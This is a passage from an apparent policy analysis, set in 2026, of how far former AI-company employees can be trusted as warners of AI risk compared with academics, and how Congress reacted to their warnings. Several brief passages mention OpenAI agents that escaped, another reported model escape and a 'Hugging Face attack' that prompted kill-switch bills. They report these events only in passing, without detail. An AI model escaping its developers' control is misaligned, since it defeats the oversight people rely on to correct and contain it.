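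Resentment over his dismissal could easily affect what Aschenbrenner says about OpenAI. By his account, though, he complained about security while he still worked there, so the dismissal can't have caused that complaint. William Saunders, who resigned, also testified that security was weak, but the two had worked on the same Superalignment team and may have influenced each other. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 has little to do with how OpenAI treated him, and his investment fund is a better reason to be wary of the forecast.

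The fund is also called Situational Awareness. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that he launched it in 2024 with $100 million from prominent technology investors. It bought shares in businesses that he expected to benefit as AI companies built more infrastructure, such as makers of chips and memory, cloud computing providers and power companies. It also took a private stake in Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*

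The bet did extremely well at first, and in late July 2026 Aschenbrenner reported a return of 439% for the first half of the year. Days later, AI stocks fell and the banks that had lent to the fund demanded some of their money back. Borrowing magnifies losses. A fund that invests $3 for every $1 of its own loses 60% of its own money if its holdings fall by 20%. Entrepreneur reports that Situational Awareness sold roughly $20 billion of stock in about 30 hours, much of it to the rival fund Citadel at a discount, and shrank from $30 billion at the start of July to about $8 billion. The Decoder, citing CNBC, puts the fund's peak at $45 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that by November he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and trade with borrowed money again.

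His losses don't refute his forecast. As The Decoder points out, companies are building the infrastructure he predicted, and he lost money because he had borrowed so much. Having money at stake also gave him a reason most commentators lack to get the forecast right. But he gains if investors believe AI will keep growing quickly, and he would lose from a long pause in development. His policy advice, especially his argument that the United States must stay ahead, warrants the most caution because no later event will settle it as clearly as the end of 2027 will settle the AGI forecast.

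### Rivals, nonprofits and their donors

Moving to a rival is common in this industry. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, arguing that they would be more responsible, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. When people who now work at Anthropic criticise OpenAI's safety record, they therefore also help their employer recruit staff and win customers. Jan Leike announced his move to Anthropic less than two weeks after he publicly criticised OpenAI in May 2024.

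Other former employees formed ties to another AI company after speaking out. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the names on an open letter of the same title by employees of frontier AI companies. It lists a Daniel M Ziegler at Anthropic, evidently the Daniel Ziegler who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter as a former OpenAI employee. A job he took afterwards couldn't have affected his decision to sign unless he was already hoping for it. Even if he was, the 2024 letter's demands applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

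Former employees who start or join nonprofits depend on donors. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project relies on donations, and Miles Brundage now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Donors to such groups usually worry about AI already, so a group that concluded the danger was small might struggle to raise money.

Some of the largest donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early investors in Anthropic. A nonprofit that hoped for their support might hesitate to criticize Anthropic in particular. A legislator could reasonably ask a witness who pays for their work, though these investments don't show that any donor has influenced a particular report.

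### Academics and current staff

Legislators often turn to academics for a more independent view, but many academics have industry ties too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A professor who hopes for another grant from a company, or for access to its computers, has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

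Some academics also work, or have worked, for the companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an OpenAI employee, and Dawn Song, known for her computer security work at Berkeley, signed it as a vice president at Meta. Geoffrey Hinton, also a professor, worked at Google for about ten years and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

Current staff have the strongest ties to their company. It pays them, they usually own equity in it, and it can dismiss them, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, told viewers of a video interview to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

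The table asks the same questions about all of these people.

| Person | Gains if AI companies prosper? | Gains if people believe the warning? | Reason for resentment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Yes, through OpenAI equity | Publicity, but no AI job or fund | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes, if he still has his OpenAI equity | Yes, his nonprofit forecasts AI | Possibly, after the dispute over equity |
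| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Yes, through his fund | Yes, unless it leads to a slowdown | Yes, OpenAI dismissed him |
| A current safety researcher at Anthropic | Yes, through salary and usually equity | Yes, her team may grow | Usually little |
| A professor with an industry grant | Yes, through future grants | Yes, if she studies AI risk | Usually little |

Everyone in the table has some ties. The former employees mostly have weaker financial links to the companies than current staff do, but they are more likely to have a grudge. A professor without industry money would do better on both counts, but wouldn't have seen how a company works from the inside.

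### Who leaves and speaks

Even if every former employee were free of ties, the ones who speak in public wouldn't be a representative sample of those who worked there. People who are alarmed have a reason to resign and say so, while those who are content tend to stay, or to leave for a better job without saying publicly that they were content.

People who are alarmed about AI can be heavily overrepresented among the former employees who speak publicly. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them are alarmed about AI. Suppose 5% of the alarmed employees leave and speak publicly, but only 0.1% of the others do. On average, 5 alarmed people (5% of 100) and 0.9 others (0.1% of 900) would speak. The alarmed would make up about 85% of the speakers (5 ÷ 5.9), though they are only 10% of the staff.

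The next table keeps the same invented rates of speaking out and changes only the number of alarmed staff.

| Alarmed staff out of 1,000 | Alarmed people who speak | Others who speak | Share of speakers who are alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 500 | 25 | 0.5 | 98% |

A newspaper reader would have trouble telling a company with 100 alarmed employees from one with 500, because nearly everyone who speaks publicly is alarmed in both cases. About four times as many people from the second company speak, but that helps only if the reader knows how likely an alarmed employee is to go public. Nobody knows that rate, and it probably changes with the job market and the exit agreements.

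Selection bias matters much less for inside facts. One engineer can reveal that a company's access controls don't work, however unusual her opinions are. But selection bias matters a great deal when a former employee says that "everyone" inside is frightened, or when a reader infers this from a series of resignations.

### What people who stayed have said

Listening to people who stayed is the obvious way to correct for this. When Coxon wrote in September 2026 that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", two researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Nolan noted that earlier resignations with similar warnings had not drawn such endorsements from key staff.

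Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. (Scripps News mistakenly reported this as under 10%.) He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a follow-up, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

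Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, made a broader claim about his colleagues. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was speaking for himself. Both men work on safety, and people often choose that work because they already worry about AI, so these two may not be typical of their colleagues.

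#### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of employees had signed a statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The website showed 1,171 signatories at one point, and Scripps News later counted nearly 1,400. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Coxon also signed while he was still at Anthropic.

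The letter's demands are more modest than many people assumed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports the letter and notes that it calls for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and doesn't spell out the danger of extinction. A person could sign it without sharing Hubinger's estimate.

thezvi also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories on 28 July by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The result was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The difference between the first two fits Coxon's remark that Anthropic's staff took the stakes more seriously, but Anthropic's staff could also see that their chief executive had signed. The Google figure is less reliable because some of the signatories worked in other parts of Google.

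These percentages are minimums, because some people who agreed with the letter may never have seen it or may have preferred not to get involved. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous, so almost a quarter of the signatories didn't want to be named even on a fairly cautious statement.

Signing the letter was safer than it might look. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence of what staff were willing to say with their employers' approval, but weaker evidence of what they would say without it.

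#### Interviews and surveys

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who is still at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative because Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented.

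A random survey of a company's staff would be much better, but no frontier AI company appears to have published one. The nearest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general. The research group AI Impacts ran one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. On one question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, 1,489 people gave a median probability of 10% and an average of 18%, which was higher because some people gave very large numbers. Only about a tenth of those contacted took part, so this survey may also have a selection problem if worried researchers were more likely to answer.

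In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

Together, these sources establish that serious worry about AI is common among the people who build it, including some of the most senior, so Coxon was not describing a few eccentrics. But nobody can say whether a tenth of the staff are worried or most of them. The number of people who hold the belief also doesn't show that it is true. Colleagues read the same papers, see the same internal results and talk to each other, so their judgements are far from independent. The companies also attract people who already take these ideas seriously. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety.

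### The charge of self-interested alarm

Sceptics think the alarm is raised because it's good for business. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that people have often dismissed such predictions as a way for technology leaders to advertise their products and present themselves as the best people to control them. Warning that a model is dangerous may also make it sound capable to customers. Others suspect that the companies want rules that would help the industry's leaders.

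David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has repeatedly made this second charge, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. If every new model needed testing and approval, a company worth over a trillion dollars could afford the lawyers and the delay, but a start-up might not. In August 2026, according to a Freedom Bunker article that takes his side, he compared one proposal to the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for their licences. Sacks accepts that losing control of AI is a legitimate worry but says the companies exaggerate it far beyond the evidence.

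Anthropic answers that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. Sacks also has an interest, since he is a venture capitalist and strict rules could hurt the kind of start-ups that venture capitalists fund. His argument about costs may still be right, and a legislator can test it by asking which companies a bill would cover and how much they would have to spend.

The advertising theory explains executives' warnings better than it explains Hubinger's. A company preparing for one of the largest share sales in history would hardly promote itself by announcing that it had no plan for controlling its future products. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that week, he similarly said he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

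The theory that warnings about AI are secretly marketing fits former employees even less well. Coxon and Kokotajlo were both prepared to lose valuable equity. Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly opposed OpenAI's position on SB 1047, and Alex Turner fought Google's Pentagon contract while he still worked there. This evidence doesn't apply to every former employee, because some left with valuable stock and never opposed their employer's lobbying. Even a sincere warning can help a large company if lawmakers respond with a badly designed rule.

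Another test of independence is whether a warning excuses the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is convenient for a company that would rather keep going. Irving disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. The companies' own behaviour gives his view some support. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and September without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks or more because of worries about security and alignment.

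## How policymakers received them, compared with academics

Few lawmakers can check a claim about an unreleased AI model, so they have to decide how much to believe the person making it. Psychologists have studied such decisions since 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students thought an article on nuclear-powered submarines was by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the atomic bomb laboratory, while others thought it came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across four topics, a net 23% or so of readers moved toward the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with about 7% when it was distrusted, although both groups learned the same facts.

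Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument better than its source. Later researchers could reproduce this effect only under certain conditions, but it is still a reason not to judge a warning by the first week's reaction alone.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

In 1953 Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, meaning how likely the audience thinks a source is to know the truth and to tell it. A company executive may seem expert but not trustworthy, because he is selling the product.

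A former employee can seem both well informed and honest to policymakers, having recently seen the systems and no longer drawing a salary from the company that makes them. An academic without access to unreleased models may seem just as honest but less well informed. That impression is partly unfair. Yoshua Bengio knows more about how neural networks learn than most OpenAI employees do, but he can't say how the company's unreleased models behaved in recent tests.

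Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave almost exactly these two reasons for valuing their witnesses at the September 2024 Senate hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal tells them they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues", and Hawley adds that they "don't have quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture". However, both senators were comparing the witnesses with executives, and neither said he believed them more than he would a professor.

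People also find a speaker more persuasive when the message is unexpected from someone in that position. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed this in 1978 with political speeches about pollution. An engineer who criticises a company he owns shares in benefits from the same surprise, whereas people expect a professor who studies AI risk to warn about it. The advantage probably shrinks with repetition, and by October 2026 David Robinson was already calling the public resignation a cliché.

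When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, as many as for any other group. But in August 2023, before a private Senate forum on AI, Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had been invited, complained that the Senate had invited too few academics and civil society groups. She suspected that many people in government "falsely assume those groups are less familiar with the tech", according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* (2023).

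### Who Congress hears from

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) sorts 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types by affiliation. Government officials were the largest group throughout, while the share from think tanks and research organisations gradually grew.

They also estimated how analytical each witness was from the proportion of their words associated with reasoning and information. Officials and researchers scored highest. Citizens who represented no organisation scored near the bottom, using about 32 fewer of these words than officials in testimony of average length (1,923 words). A former employee who hasn't taken another job might well count as such a citizen. The measure would then undervalue someone like William Saunders, whose statement that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 mattered because of what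 he had seen, not how he reasoned.

An invitation to testify doesn't prove that policymakers believe the witness. Committee chairs control the list, and Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited more researchers when they were exploring a subject, and more unions and trade associations once they had a bill to promote. Congress also became worse at finding scientists after 1995, when the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on technical subjects. The committees that had relied on it most then invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses. Committees can still learn of a former employee through a viral post, without their staff having to search for him.

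For AI specifically, Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses divide roughly as follows:

- eight from technology companies
- five academics, two of whom Leach also counts as partly from industry
- three from the news and broadcasting industries
- one state official
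- the four "insiders" of September 2024, three of whom had worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, while the fourth had sat on OpenAI's board

Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's claims and often dropped its caveats. Sam Altman, for example, said AI might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

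A witness with inside access could persuade senators to take AGI seriously, but they too could repeat her claims without the uncertainty. Helen Toner had relayed a wide range of predictions for AGI, the shortest being one to three years. In his opening remarks in September 2024, Blumenthal called one to three years "the latest prediction" and said that such AI was "here and now".

The Senate's largest effort to consult experts took place before any of the twelve former employees discussed here had left. Four senators led by Chuck Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with 165 guests according to Fortune (2023). Bengio attended the one on AI risk with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities (*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer's office).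 Other sessions were less balanced. The forum on national security had only two civil society groups and one labour union among its 21 guests, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that local officials were uncertain about AI's effects and felt unprepared to make decisions about it. Like politicians in Washington, they have to rely on experts, but the findings don't establish which experts they trust.

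None of these studies compares how lawmakers respond to former employees and to academics. A researcher could adapt Hovland and Weiss's method by sending legislative staff the same warning, attributed to either a professor or a former OpenAI engineer, and asking what they would advise their boss to do. Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from real warnings, which differed in much more than who gave them.

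### Four warnings and what followed

| Warning | Lawmakers' response within about two months | What else could explain the response |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Stuart Russell testify to the Senate, July 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish a framework for AI legislation, including licences for developers | Altman had already proposed licensing, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified with the professors |
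| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Five senators question OpenAI about safety and its treatment of staff; Chuck Grassley asks for its employment agreements | The Washington Post had reported on rushed safety testing and the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC |
| "Insiders" hearing, September 2024 | Senators praise the witnesses but pass no AI safety law | Congress was about to leave for an election |
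| Jacob Coxon's post, September 2026 | Dozens of members call for action, and several promote bills | AI security incidents, statements by the companies and another election |

Policymakers paid attention to Bengio and Russell in 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework on 8 September, about six weeks after the two professors testified. But the professors had also signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Leach quotes Blumenthal's answer to people who wanted a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." He accepted their general concern about the danger but rejected a pause, the most drastic remedy. A year later, at the insiders' hearing, he still described the framework as a draft.

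The 2024 letter led to more specific questions. On 22 July, four Democratic senators and one independent wrote to Altman to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research and whether it would stop using non-disparagement agreements. Former employees and reporters had supplied the facts behind these questions, though professors could have asked them too. Only five of the hundred senators signed the letter to Altman.

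At the insiders' hearing, Saunders endorsed the independent oversight body and transparency rules in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. The senators were already committed to these ideas, so his testimony supported their position but didn't change it. Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing the framework.

#### The reaction to Coxon

Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 got nearly 76 million views within hours, according to a Deadline figure cited in International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Reuters, in CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, judged the reaction broader than that to earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and noted that it included lawmakers who rarely engage forcefully with AI policy.

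Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted Congress to reduce the risks but thought it should act prudently because "we need AI to flourish". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning".

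The leaders who controlled the timetable were less moved. Republicans held both chambers, and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of a wider effort. The House had four more working days before the election. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, but it adjourned anyway.

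Not every Democrat found Coxon persuasive either. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Unlike Hovland's students, who had judged a claim by its source, this lawmaker judged Coxon by his claim, and his years at OpenAI and Anthropic apparently made no difference. A more modest warning might have been more persuasive to this lawmaker, but it would have been unlikely to reach the 76 million views that Coxon's did. Even so, the lawmaker supported a select committee, mainly because it would spare other members' staff the work of learning about AI.

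### Why Congress reacted in September 2026

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) and John Thune (the Republican leader) behind one bill. This can't be right, because Thune had already said in July that the bill had long been under way, according to CNA. The other main proposals, or their origins, also predated Coxon's post.

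| Proposal | Status before 8 September |
|---|---|
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill on catastrophic risks, with Cruz's help | Already being drafted in July |
| House bill requiring independent security audits | Introduced in July by six members from both parties |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence | Announced by 4 September |
| Ted Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill | A response to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
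| Gallego's select committee | No public proposal found in the September coverage |

The summer's security incidents therefore better explain the contents of the bills. The letters Hawley and Blumenthal sent to OpenAI that week were about its escaped agents, not Coxon, and several other lawmakers had sent similar letters in the weeks before.

The incidents explain the timing less well. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found lawmakers preoccupied with other things on 4 September, even though the Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks and Reuters had revealed another escape that day. Dozens of members spoke up the following week. A return to Washington can't fully explain the change, because the Senate was away until 14 September. Coxon gave members a short, quotable statement to respond to, and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic,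 had said within hours that he was right. Some of the delay may also have been the time members needed to absorb the latest incidents.

Calls from company leaders came too late to explain the first wave. OpenAI pressed for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, and Amodei published his essay about pacing AI development on the 12th. Lawmakers could later cite the companies' support against opponents of regulation, though. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Many company employees, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so Coxon's audience had already heard that people in the industry were worried.

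The election explains who spoke and how much they promised. Democrats could blame Republican leaders for inaction and promise to deal with AI themselves in 2027, without having to pass anything in September. CNA also noted that the Democrats calling for rules included possible presidential candidates. But electoral advantage can't easily explain Cruz, who wasn't up for re-election. Politicians also campaign on an issue only when they think voters care about it. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than extinction.

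Concern in Congress was not new. An article republished by Rep. Min's office describes a spring 2026 meeting at which Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised a company's use of AI in its factories at the same meeting.

Coxon's post most likely led policymakers who were already worried to say so publicly sooner than they otherwise would have. Lieu already supported his kill switch bill, and he called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing it.

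### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton makes the comparison harder because he is both an academic and a former employee. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he was a vice president there until he resigned in 2023.

Sanders invited him to brief members of Congress on 16 September 2026, along with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) described the briefing as bipartisan. Axios first reported the plan the day after Coxon's post. Sanders evidently didn't think he needed a new defector to hold his colleagues' attention, since none of the three speakers had recently left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google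 DeepMind.

Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to establish safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He based this on other researchers' shortening timelines and on AI systems that now help design better ones. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

None of this required inside access. Hinton had been out of Google for more than three years, longer than Daniel Kokotajlo had been out of OpenAI when he testified in New York. Hinton's scientific reputation established him as an expert on neural networks in general, and leaving Google helped persuade people that he meant what he said. The one-year deadline was his judgement, and his Nobel Prize and former job at Google don't make such a forecast easy to check.

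Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's Korean report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that Congress should take seriously even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity, but that it wasn't ready to seek a global solution. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said afterward that people had only the last few minutes left to gain meaningful control over AI agents, whereas Hinton had said a year.

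The low Republican turnout doesn't prove that Republicans trust Hinton less than Coxon. Posting about a viral thread takes a few minutes, whereas attending means accepting an invitation from Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence. Ban and colleagues found that partisan considerations affect which outsiders committees listen to, and these considerations may also affect which meetings members attend.

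Unlike a hearing, the briefing produced no transcript and the speakers took no oath, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, so the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters. A private briefing lets members ask naive questions without embarrassment, but nobody can later compare what an expert told them with what happened.

### What academics could add

Academics usually work from evidence that others can examine. A professor who claims that a training method makes models deceptive can publish the experiment for other researchers to repeat, but Saunders couldn't publish OpenAI's access logs. Academics may have signed confidentiality agreements for particular projects, but most owe no general duty of secrecy to an AI company, so they can answer a senator's follow-up question without first considering whether a contract allows it.

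Peer review is slow, though, so a paper on a model released in January may appear after the company has replaced it. Peer review also can't reveal what a company has kept to itself. And some of what academics tell Congress isn't peer reviewed. Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and Leach notes that he didn't explain at the hearing how he got that figure.

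The academics' greater advantage may be breadth. Bengio chairs an international panel that reviews research on AI risk. Around 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sent reviewers for its *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The companies could correct mistakes about their own systems, though they could also press for softer wording. A former employee's essay normally gets no comparable review and covers only one or two companies.

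Universities also have people who know how to write and enforce laws. During the week of Coxon's post, The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* quoted Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, who supported independent audits and carefully designed reviews before a model's release. Coxon could tell Congress that the companies were racing, but he had not learned from his work on pretraining how a government should accredit an auditor.

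Former employees and academics can strengthen each other's case, as when Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the former employees' 2024 letter. The five senators who wrote to OpenAI that July didn't say whether the endorsements had influenced them, so it's unclear how much the endorsements helped.

Agreement between former employees and academics is weaker evidence than it looks when both rely on the same people. Hinton told reporters that "a lot of the researchers" now expected superintelligence within a few years. Some of the best-known researchers who say so work or have worked at frontier AI companies. A lawmaker who heard the prediction from Coxon and then from Hinton might have counted two independent experts, although Hinton was partly reporting what people like Coxon believe. Their agreement would deserve more weight if it were about something each had observed separately.

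### Influence on legislation

The best-documented influence on a major AI safety law came largely from academics. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on the most capable AI models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his office said the law was responsive to the report's recommendations.

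Former employees had asked for whistleblower protection a year earlier, in the "right to warn" letter. They may have helped put the issue on the experts' agenda, but Newsom's office credited the experts.

The U.S. Senate's AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the Insight Forums, wrote in its 2024 policy roadmap that the forums had helped inform its work. It thanked more than 150 participants from companies, universities, unions and other groups, so the roadmap cannot be credited to any one kind of expert. The roadmap made recommendations to committees and had no legal force.

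Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to crediting the 2026 resignations with a change of policy. "Safety researchers are resigning," she said after Coxon's post, and she also cited escaping models and racing companies as reasons for Congress to act. By December she was rewriting her FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Coxon had warned about this kind of development, but so had Hinton and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, and the resignations were only one of at least three reasons Trahan gave.

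New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin sponsored a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties AI companies pay, The Straits Times reported on the morning of the October hearing. Menin had urged whistleblowers to testify, so she clearly valued them as sources. But her bill was already before the council, so that day's testimony could at most have helped it pass.

Gallego's proposal for a select committee was still undecided at the start of December. Hakeem Jeffries, who was about to become House speaker, hadn't ruled it out, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. After an AI incident, the caucus plans to ask its members' contacts in industry, government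 and the intelligence agencies what went wrong. The announced plan doesn't mention universities or former employees.
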